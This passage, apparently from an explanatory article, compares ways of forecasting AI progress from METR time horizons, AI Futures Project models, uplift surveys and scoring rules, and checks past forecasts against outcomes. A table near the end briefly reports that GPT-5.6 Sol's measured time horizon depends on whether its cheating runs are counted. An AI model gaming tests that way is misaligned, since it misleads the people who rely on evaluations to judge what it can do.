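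The lack of a visible slowdown is good evidence against a ceiling near today's time horizons, but almost no evidence for or against one at 1,000 hours, or about six working months. On an S-curve with ceiling K, the doubling time at time horizon H is roughly d / (1 − H/K), where d is the doubling time without a ceiling. If d were 131 days, a ceiling of 1,000 hours would lengthen the doubling time at 12 hours by less than two days. A measurement with an interval of 5 to 66 hours could not detect that difference.

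The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, argues that time horizons may grow faster than exponentially. One reason is that AI speeds up AI research. Another is that each doubling may need less improvement in the model than the one before. Somebody who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year one, whereas going from one-hour tasks to two-day tasks takes new skills, such as planning and keeping track of decisions. A third reason is that AI systems may eventually match people on tasks of every length, in which case no finite time horizon would describe them.

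That last argument works if agents are compared with people, but METR's time horizon uses a fixed success rate. People also succeed less often on longer tasks, so an agent as good as a person would still have a finite time horizon on METR's scale.

Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the first takes 131 days. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, agents would reach these time horizons:

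| Time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | June 2027 | April 2027 |
| One working year | September 2028 | January 2028 |
| 100 working years | February 2031 | November 2028 |
| Infinite | Never | September 2029 |

The two curves reach a time horizon of one working month two months apart, and 100 working years more than two years apart. The time horizon becomes infinite after 131 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,310 days. This wait doesn't depend on the starting value, so it would be the same even for an agent with a time horizon of one second.

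In 2025, the blogger titotal criticised the model behind *AI 2027*. One of his main objections was that its forecast hardly depended on how capable current agents were. He argued that such a forecast mostly reflects the assumed growth curve, which had little support from past data or the authors' arguments. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but maintained that faster-than-exponential growth was plausible enough to deserve substantial weight. The group later built a new model, which still allows for such growth.

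Titotal's complaint applies to the new model too. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, points out that the setting for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes could by itself move the new model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can determine this setting, because time horizons are too poorly defined. Moss found that four different growth curves fit METR's data about equally well, so the data don't settle the question either.

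### Estimating time horizons from other tests

Forecasters who don't want to wait for METR's measurements can use the benchmark scores that developers publish on the day of release. They combine the scores into one capability score C, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fit a line to the models METR has already measured:

log₂ H = a + b × C

In February 2026, before METR had published a result for Claude Opus 4.6, one forecaster used this method to predict the time horizons of that model and GPT-5.3 Codex. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to Epoch's data, recalculated the capability scores from ten benchmarks of agent work or difficult reasoning, and fitted the line to eight models, giving stronger models more weight. The forecast for Codex was close to the 8.7 hours that the forecaster's Twitter followers had predicted on average. The forecast for Opus 4.6 was far above their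 average of 7.9 hours, almost entirely because of the model's very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles.

Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, including an even higher one on ARC-AGI-2. The statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the same scores, so its difficulty estimate fell for ARC-AGI-2 and rose for SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs. The estimated time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell slightly below that of Codex, although neither model had changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest estimate, at 11 hours. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.4 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

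With so few models and benchmarks, a single result can reorder the estimates. Developers also choose which scores to publish and have an incentive to leave out weak ones. The forecaster suspected selective reporting and guessed a time horizon of 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 instead of using the statistical estimate.

Forecasters can also use an index to look further ahead. The record on Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, and a common rule of thumb is that each five-point rise doubles the 80% time horizon. That gives 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. This is close to METR's 131 days, but it isn't independent confirmation, because forecasters derived the rule from METR's time horizons.

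### Forecasting from compute

Compute-based forecasts, like the one by Whitfill and colleagues, start from projections of training compute and algorithms instead of extending a past trend over time. This lets them include a planned slowdown in spending, which a trend line would leave out.

The model's forecasts depend on how fast effective compute grows and how much that growth lengthens time horizons. Kwa assumes that compute currently grows 2.6x a year and software efficiency 5x, so effective compute grows 13x. If 1% more effective compute lengthens time horizons by 0.45%, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, time horizons double every seven months. For them to double every 131 days, 1% more effective compute would have to lengthen them by about 0.75%. If recent time horizons have doubled that quickly, either effective compute has been growing faster than 13x a year or Whitfill and colleagues'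 estimate is too low for recent models. A forecaster can fit the model to recent time horizons without finding out which explanation is correct.

### From a time horizon to an event

People usually want to know the date of a 2,000-hour time horizon because it helps them estimate when something else will happen, such as the arrival of an automated coder. The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

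To turn a time horizon into a date for such an event, a forecaster has to choose a required time horizon H*, a success rate, and a factor G for how much shorter time horizons are on real work than on the benchmark. The wait is then

t = d × log₂(G × H* / H₀)

where H₀ is today's time horizon at the chosen success rate. The table starts from Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with time horizons of 186 minutes at 80% success and 17.4 hours at 50%, and uses a constant doubling time of four months. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, so the third row is especially uncertain.

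| Requirement | Date |
|---|---|
| 80% success on one working year | June 2029 |
| 80% success on one working month | April 2028 |
| 50% success on one working year | August 2028 |
| 80% success on three working years | End of 2029 |
| 80% success on one working year, with real work 12 times harder | August 2030 |

These choices alone move the date by more than two years. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, and he and Lifland shortened their doubling times to around four months. Together with other changes, these revisions moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the table, the lower requirement accounts for six months of that shift.

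How much time horizons on real work differ from those on benchmarks depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks, but two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. OpenAI's success rates imply a much larger factor of about 18. If time horizons double every four months, the difference between a factor of three and a factor of 18 is about ten months of progress.

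Some events depend on much more than what AI models can do. In *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), Malo, Yu and Qiu extend a doubling time of 129 days to ask when companies might build their own software instead of buying it. They stress that this is an extrapolation, not a forecast that customers will switch, because a company also has to check, secure and maintain what an agent builds. Companies could therefore keep buying software even if agents reach every time horizon in the table.

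### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's model simulates AI development many times, with different values for its 33 parameters in each run. In every run, compute and human research produce better AI, which speeds up the research. The original version used METR's time horizons to set the level of effective compute at which an automated coder arrives.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead saw huge weaknesses in their own time-horizon approach. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) states that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two alternative methods, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They came to prefer the method based on coding uplift.

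Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. They subtract one because an uplift of 1x means that AI has no effect. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x in August 2026, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and would happen by May 2028.

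All three inputs are uncertain. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x doubled every two months. Kokotajlo et al. adjust this doubling time to about three and a half months because one of the models in that period was unusually strong for its date. With that doubling time, the automated coder arrives in November 2027. If the uplift in August was only 1.2x, the upper figure from METR's trial of developers, and the doubling time is five months, it arrives in May 2029.

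The three methods gave similar dates, which the authors took as mildly encouraging. Each of them then weighted the methods and adjusted the result by judgement:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

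These forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can, so a deliberate pause would make all the dates later.

The group also uses its own scenario, *AI 2027*, to measure progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At the slower pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The calculation assumes that progress will stay at the same fraction of the predicted pace, even though the later part of the scenario depends on AI accelerating research, which contributes little to the early part.

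### The November 2026 update

METR's study of Anthropic changed the group's forecasts more than any new time horizon had. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. In August, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

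The new forecasts are for a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update uses several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing promising ideas and experiments | July or September 2027 |
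| Extend the uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much uplift each extra point on Epoch's index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures model's runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

None of these methods starts from a time horizon. Most of the simple ones also ignore the speed-up that automation would bring, so their dates could be too late if the other assumptions are right. But they draw on overlapping evidence from a few companies, so if staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates would be too early at once.

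The last method is a standard way to update a simulation, but the runs it keeps here had very low probability in the model, and they usually assume AI that already has the research taste of a median researcher. If the model lacks some other cause of the speed-up, filtering will select runs that match the speed-up for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date became later because the remaining runs had slower growth.

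All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many forecasters are reacting late, since the companies had been describing their internal pace for months. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027 within three months, which shows how much these forecasts still depend on the latest evidence.

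### METR's simpler model

Kwa built his model in about 15 hours as a simplified version of the AI Futures model, with eight parameters instead of 33. It doesn't use time horizons. It asks what fraction f of AI research tasks AI can do, and predicts when f reaches 99%:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour and C is compute. The constants α and ζ set how much labour and compute help, and β sets how quickly software improvements get harder. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast automation rises with effective compute.

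The term L / (1 − f) assumes that people work only on the tasks AI can't do. If AI takes over 75% of the tasks and does them very quickly, people can spend all their time on the other 25% and get four times as much done. At 99% they get 100 times as much done, but with middle values for the constants, this hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research output by only about 2.6, because compute for experiments matters more.

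The most important guess in the model is how much AI must improve to automate more work. Kwa assumes that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute. Suppose AI could do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026, the middle of his range, and effective compute keeps growing 13x a year. Then 99% automation comes around January 2029 if the multiple is 4.5 and in spring 2034 if it is 67. The full model also includes slower growth of compute and staff from about 2029, harder software problems and AI's help with research. Its median date is in 2032.

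Several of Kwa's assumptions make his forecast date later, including that AI never automates everything and that time horizons can't speed up by themselves. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it down. His model can't support a claim that strong, since its parameter ranges are educated guesses, partly taken from other models of the same kind. He also says he can't test it on earlier years because AI automated so little research before 2025.

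### Asking people

Surveys can produce forecasts without a mathematical model. The organiser asks experts or experienced forecasters when an event will happen, or by what dates they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, and then usually takes the median of the answers. Respondents can consider evidence that no formula includes, such as a planned law, a shortage of chips or a suspicion that a benchmark is misleading.

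Survey forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Someone who expects an automated coder in 2028 may expect AI to do every white-collar job ten years later, so two surveys that define "human-level AI" differently can disagree even if their respondents hold the same views. Averaging forecasts works best when people make different mistakes, but many respondents have looked at the same METR chart. The Twitter followers who predicted a time horizon of 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 were a little too cautious on average, and more answers would probably not have fixed that.

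Disagreement between forecasters is also a poor measure of their uncertainty. In August the median dates of the three AI Futures forecasters spanned 26 months, while Lifland's own range from a 10% to a 90% chance spanned 43 years.

### What the intervals cover

Each method can produce an interval, but the intervals describe different things.

| Method | Uncertainty the interval includes | Uncertainty it leaves out |
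|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Which tasks METR drew and how agents did on them | Errors in human task times, the starting year, the shape of future growth |
| Regression on an index | Scatter of measured models around the line | Which scores developers publish, whether the line continues |
| Compute-based model | The ranges chosen for its parameters | Missing causes of progress, wrong equations |
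| AI Futures model | Ranges for many parameters, including faster-than-exponential growth | Wrong equations, deliberate slowdowns |
| Survey | Spread of the answers, or each person's own doubts | Mistakes that most people share |

The 95% interval for METR's trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days per doubling, which implies that models will reach a time horizon of one working month between March and October 2027. Varying the starting year and task set gives dates from January 2027 to April 2028, a range twice as wide, so a forecaster who reports only the statistical interval leaves out the larger part of the uncertainty.

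Using an entirely different set of tasks can change time horizon estimates far more than the move to TH1.1 did. Estimates from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, were at one point almost four times as long as METR's, though they doubled at a similar rate. At 131 days per doubling, a fourfold difference equals nearly nine months of progress.

More data won't necessarily narrow the forecasts. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked how much another year of data should reduce the uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive, the reply was that the range of likely dates should shrink on average but could easily grow. If progress looks slow, the likely dates move into years when compute and staff are growing more slowly, and a small difference in ability can then mean a wait of many years.

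## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Most forecasts of METR's time horizons have so far been too low. Forecasts that extended the original seven-month doubling trend were too low within half a year, and so were many that assumed somewhat faster growth. The best-known exception is the scenario *AI 2027*, in which time horizons grow much faster than they actually have. Several forecasts are for the end of 2026, so their errors can still change.

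### Calibration and scoring

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. When they give a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, the outcome should fall inside it about 60% of the time. A calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

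A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe. For yes-or-no questions, a common proper rule is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that a company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by only 25%. Her forecast will score 0.01 if this doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

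Nobody can score a forecast that doesn't include a number. For example, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who sees "a reasonable chance" of a catastrophe or the overthrow of the government within six months. "A reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%.

For a range from l to u, a proper rule is the interval score:

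score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the outcome, if it lies outside)

Here α is the probability the forecaster leaves outside the range. For a 60% range, α is 0.4, and each unit by which the outcome misses the range adds a penalty of five points. Raising the upper end slightly always widens the range by that amount, but it reduces the penalty by five times as much if the outcome lies above the range. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by setting the upper end where they see a one-in-five chance of a higher outcome, which is the 80th percentile. The same reasoning puts the lower end at the 20th percentile.

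Cotra's January forecast for the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 ranged from about 15 to 40 hours. Time horizons grow exponentially, so it makes sense to measure the width of a range in doublings. Hers spans log₂(40/15), or about 1.4 doublings. The table compares it with a hypothetical range of 10 to 100 hours.

| Time horizon at the end of 2026 | Score for 15–40 hours | Score for 10–100 hours |
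|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 40 hours | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 85 hours | 6.9 | 3.3 |

In the last row, the outcome is 1.09 doublings above her range, which adds 5.4 points. Her range scores better than the wider one as long as the outcome is between about 12 and 52 hours. The outcome would be 85 hours if GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of 40 hours at its release on 3 September and growth continues at the reported doubling time of 3.6 months.

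### How much a few forecasts can show

Nguyen and Fithian used proper scoring rules to compare ways of fitting METR's curves, and had results from 228 tasks and 26 models to score against. Forecasts of the trend itself can be scored against only a handful of outcomes.

A single miss is little evidence of poor calibration, because a calibrated forecaster's 60% ranges should miss two times in five. Five forecasts are also too few to judge by. A forecaster whose 60% ranges are too narrow, and contain the outcome only 40% of the time, would still get at least three of five independent forecasts right about 32% of the time. A calibrated forecaster would get three right on average. Measuring a hit rate to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 independent forecasts.

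Forecasts about time horizons are also far from independent. If growth speeds up, the 50% time horizon, the 80% time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index all tend to end up above what forecasters expected. When n forecast errors have an average correlation r with each other, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 1.2. Asking ten forecasters one question each doesn't solve this, because they have mostly looked at the same chart and would miss the same change.

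Forecasting one surprise correctly may therefore be little evidence that a forecaster will get the next one right. Greenblatt had thought it possible that the time horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only two hours and 17 minutes. For 2026 he expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but METR then estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. He was too high for 2025 and, if METR is right, too low for 2026, so neither year alone would show whether he tends to expect too much or too little.

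### Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026

When Cotra made her forecast on 14 January, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, at about five hours. Her rule of thumb was two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours at the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. In March she calculated the forecasts that other doubling times would have given. She also noticed that she should have counted from Opus 4.5's release on 24 November, not from the start of January. The last column includes that correction.

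| Doubling time | Period it is based on | Counted from January | Counted from 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 2019–2025 | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| 118 days | Since 2024 | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2025 only | 54 hours | 69 hours |

Shifting the starting date by five weeks changes the fastest forecast by 15 hours. Even without the correction, both faster forecasts were above her upper limit of 40 hours, so her range barely allowed for the recent pace to continue.

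The first evidence against Cotra's forecast came within weeks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours on 20 February, then lowered the estimate to 12 hours on 3 March after correcting its curve fitting. One more doubling would reach her median forecast, with ten months left. Of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four on every attempt. Cotra concluded that agents were unlikely to still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours, if METR could measure it.

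Her January median was well below GPT-6 Astra's time horizon, which Faisal, citing METR's November update, gives as about a working week. That is at the top of her January range, and the year wasn't over when Astra came out, so the final value will probably be above the range. Her March guess, a revision she made after a single, very imprecise measurement, may be too high. The projected 85 hours would be above her January forecast and below her March one.

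Cotra thinks she would have forecast more accurately by extending the previous year's growth instead of the previous seven years'. That is true for time horizons in 2026. But the same method would have badly overestimated context windows, which stopped growing almost as soon as Epoch AI had fitted a trend to two years of very fast growth.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

The Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups to forecast the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with very good records in forecasting contests) and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with almost eight months of the year left, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the public's median and about 10% below the other two.

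If 80% time horizons double every 131 days after May, they will reach about 11 hours by the end of the year, roughly three times what the experts expected. That figure is also a forecast, but the experts' median forecasts can be right only if growth nearly stopped in May or the new task set gives much shorter horizons at 80% success than the old one. The first is unlikely, given the growth METR has reported at 50% success.

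The three groups' median forecasts hardly differed. At the same doubling time, the gap between the public's three hours and the superforecasters' three and a half is about a month of progress, far less than the likely error of all three forecasts. Expertise and a good forecasting record seem to have made little difference, though we can't tell much about either from one question. We also can't tell from the medians whether the groups were overconfident, because that depends on how wide a range each person gave.

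### *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, projected that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. That August, tdo (2025) posted METR's result for GPT-5, an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, in the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform*. A reader replied that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year and that no model was likely to get there in time. The reader was right, as GPT-5.2, released in December, had an 80% time horizon of 66 minutes, and even the top of its interval was only a little over two hours.

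Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes to four hours would have taken four doublings, and agents achieved about two. Another reply in the thread compared the scenario with SWE-bench scores. The record was about 64% when *AI 2027* came out. *AI 2027* forecast 85% by the end of August 2025, but the record was then 75%, so progress was again about half of what was forecast.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's own grading put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace across all the measures they could check, and a later grading put it closer to 75%. A year of the scenario takes about 18 and a half months at 65% and 16 months at 75%. An average over many measures is a better summary than either of the two above, but it can hide large differences among the measures.

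In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam writes that the scenario's fast version had agents doing months-long tasks by November 2026, while METR reported tasks of about a working week. He also says the scenario overestimates task lengths in real work by more than a factor of 100. Most of that factor comes from the gap between benchmarks and real work, so the comparison with METR's tasks is fairer. The scenario was still clearly too fast on those tasks.

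*AI 2027* may have forecast too slow a speed-up in AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz calls the twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. If he and Naam are both right, *AI 2027* was wrong about how long time horizons must be before AI can speed up research. Mowshowitz says METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. In August, the AI Futures model gave a chance of less than 4% that AI would make progress 1.7 times as fast by November. If that happened, the forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible score.

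Whether it happened is less certain than a benchmark result. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's redacted report "is missing too much", and Cotra agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. The Mother Jones article also quotes Kokotajlo, who had moved to later dates after the scenario came out, as saying that the intelligence explosion seems to be coming in 2027 after all. His return to 2027 doesn't yet count in the scenario's favour, because it is a forecast rather than an outcome.

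### Answers without written reasoning

Using data up to April 2026, *Think Fast* gave a median forecast that time horizons without written reasoning could pass seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gave a best guess of 15 to 40 minutes for that model. Models seem to have passed seven minutes more than a year early, and may have passed 30 minutes about three years early.

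The size of the error depends on how to treat tests that Astra has nearly solved. The same article's appendix gives another figure, based on only the 16 of 37 benchmarks that each allow a usable estimate for Astra. The median of those estimates is two to three minutes. According to the appendix, this is the number to compare with GPT-5.5's three minutes. By that standard, Astra shows no progress over GPT-5.5 and hasn't beaten the forecast.

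That comparison is misleading because it leaves out many of the benchmarks on which Astra improved most. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on a test of causal reasoning, from 63% to 100% on a test of following chains of facts, and from 28% to 92% on one set of visual puzzles. All three are left out because Astra now gets nearly everything right on them. The forecast was therefore probably too low, but measuring by how much will require harder tests.

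### Backtests

A backtest applies a forecasting method to older data and compares its predictions with what came later. In their backtest, Malo and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons of leading models from 2023 and 2024, then predicted the time horizons of the eight leading models that followed. All eight had longer time horizons than predicted, and the median was 3.6 times the prediction. That error equals 1.85 doublings, or about eight months at their doubling time of 129 days.

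The line was too flat because the period it was fitted to includes the 14 months after GPT-4 in which time horizons hardly grew. One speed-up caused all eight errors, so they aren't separate failures of the method. The backtest also used values from TH1.1, which METR introduced in 2026. A forecaster at the end of 2024 would not have had these values or the idea of a time horizon.

A check based on METR's first paper, from March 2025, avoids this hindsight. The paper gave a doubling time for time horizons of 212 days since 2019 and, as Cotra notes, 118 days since 2024. The table extends both trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of one hour in February 2025.

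| Model | Prediction with 212 days | Prediction with 118 days | METR's later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.7 hours | 2.6 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.4 hours | 5.0 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.1 hours | 7.6 hours | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 6.2 hours | 26 hours | about 40 hours |

Forecasts from the long-run trend were too low by a factor of two after six months and by a factor of more than six after 18 months. Those from the faster trend were never off by more than a factor of 1.6, which is good for an 18-month extrapolation. But in March 2025 the faster trend was based on about a year of data and few models, so a careful forecaster had reason to prefer the long-run trend.

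Malo and colleagues' forecasts have been tested once so far, on when models would reach a time horizon of one working week. The faster line, fitted to models released from 2023 to April 2026, gives a date around December 2026. The line fitted to all models since 2019 gives November 2027. If Astra's reported time horizon is right, the first date was about three months too late and the second about 14 months too late. The next forecast to check is that models will reach a working month in September 2027, based on the faster line, with a range from April 2027 to February 2028.

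The forecast in *METR Time Horizons* that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 is still open, with another year to run.

### When the test changes before the date arrives

Deciding which outcome to score a forecast against was harder than usual in 2026. Cotra made her forecast while METR still used TH1. By the end of November, METR had switched to TH1.1, corrected its curve fitting and, in the update by Kinniment and colleagues, introduced TH2. She didn't specify in her forecast which version should count, so the table compares her range of 15 to 40 hours with the best value available under different rules.

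| Rule for settling the forecast | Time horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TH1.1, Claude Mythos Preview | 17.4 hours | In the range, below her median |
| TH1.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, runs with cheating left out | 71 hours | Above the range |
| TH1.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating accepted | over 270 hours | Far above the range |
| TH2, GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | At the top of the range |

Her median was too high, slightly too low or far too low, depending on the rule. The rule in the last row is the most sensible, because METR doesn't trust TH1.1 above 16 hours and, as Malo and colleagues point out, no longer actively updates it. But anyone who chooses a rule after seeing the results can pick one that favours the forecaster they like.

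A measurement can also be too imprecise to show whether a forecast was right. Lee gives Opus 4.6's interval as five to 66 hours, which contains all of Cotra's range and extends beyond it at both ends. If Opus 4.6 had been the best model at the end of the year, METR's result would have been consistent with Cotra's forecast being right, too low or too high.

Revisions can also change whether an old forecast counts as right. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, so a forecast that agents would pass three hours that month would have counted as wrong. In January 2026, METR revised GPT-5's value to three hours and 34 minutes, which would have made the same forecast right. Researchers can link two scales by running the same models on both, but METR (2026) did this for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured with TH1.

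METR may not publish a measurement until some time after a model's release. For example, Astra came out on 3 September and METR's update on 20 November. A forecast for "the end of 2026" should therefore state whether it counts a value published in February 2027 for a model released in December 2026.

Some forecasts are conditional. Around the end of 2025, METR staff took part in an informal poll about the 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, and their answers applied only if METR was still reporting a comparable measure by then. This condition avoids comparing results from different tests, but it creates a bias. Fast progress can make a task set too easy, which makes METR more likely to replace the measure and the forecast more likely to lapse. The forecasts that can be scored would then come disproportionately from periods of slow progress, when low forecasts look accurate.

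Forecasters may also need a different unit of difficulty for tasks longer than a few weeks. Cotra points out that a month-long project can usually be divided among several people, while an hour of debugging can't. Her colleague Tom Cunningham therefore proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. The times for one person and for a team have been very similar on tasks of up to about 20 hours, but they could differ greatly on longer ones. If team time is the better measure of difficulty, a small improvement in the models could make the solo time horizon jump from weeks to years. A forecast of "2,000 hours by 2028" that counts one person's time would then come true much sooner than one that counts a team's calendar time.

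Forecasters can avoid most of these disputes by specifying the task set, the success rate, the treatment of cheating and the date that counts, along with a fallback in case METR replaces the task set. The fallback matters most when the forecast horizon is near the limit of the current set. METR could help by running a few strong models on both the old and new tasks each time it switches, so that a forecast made on one scale can be settled on the other.
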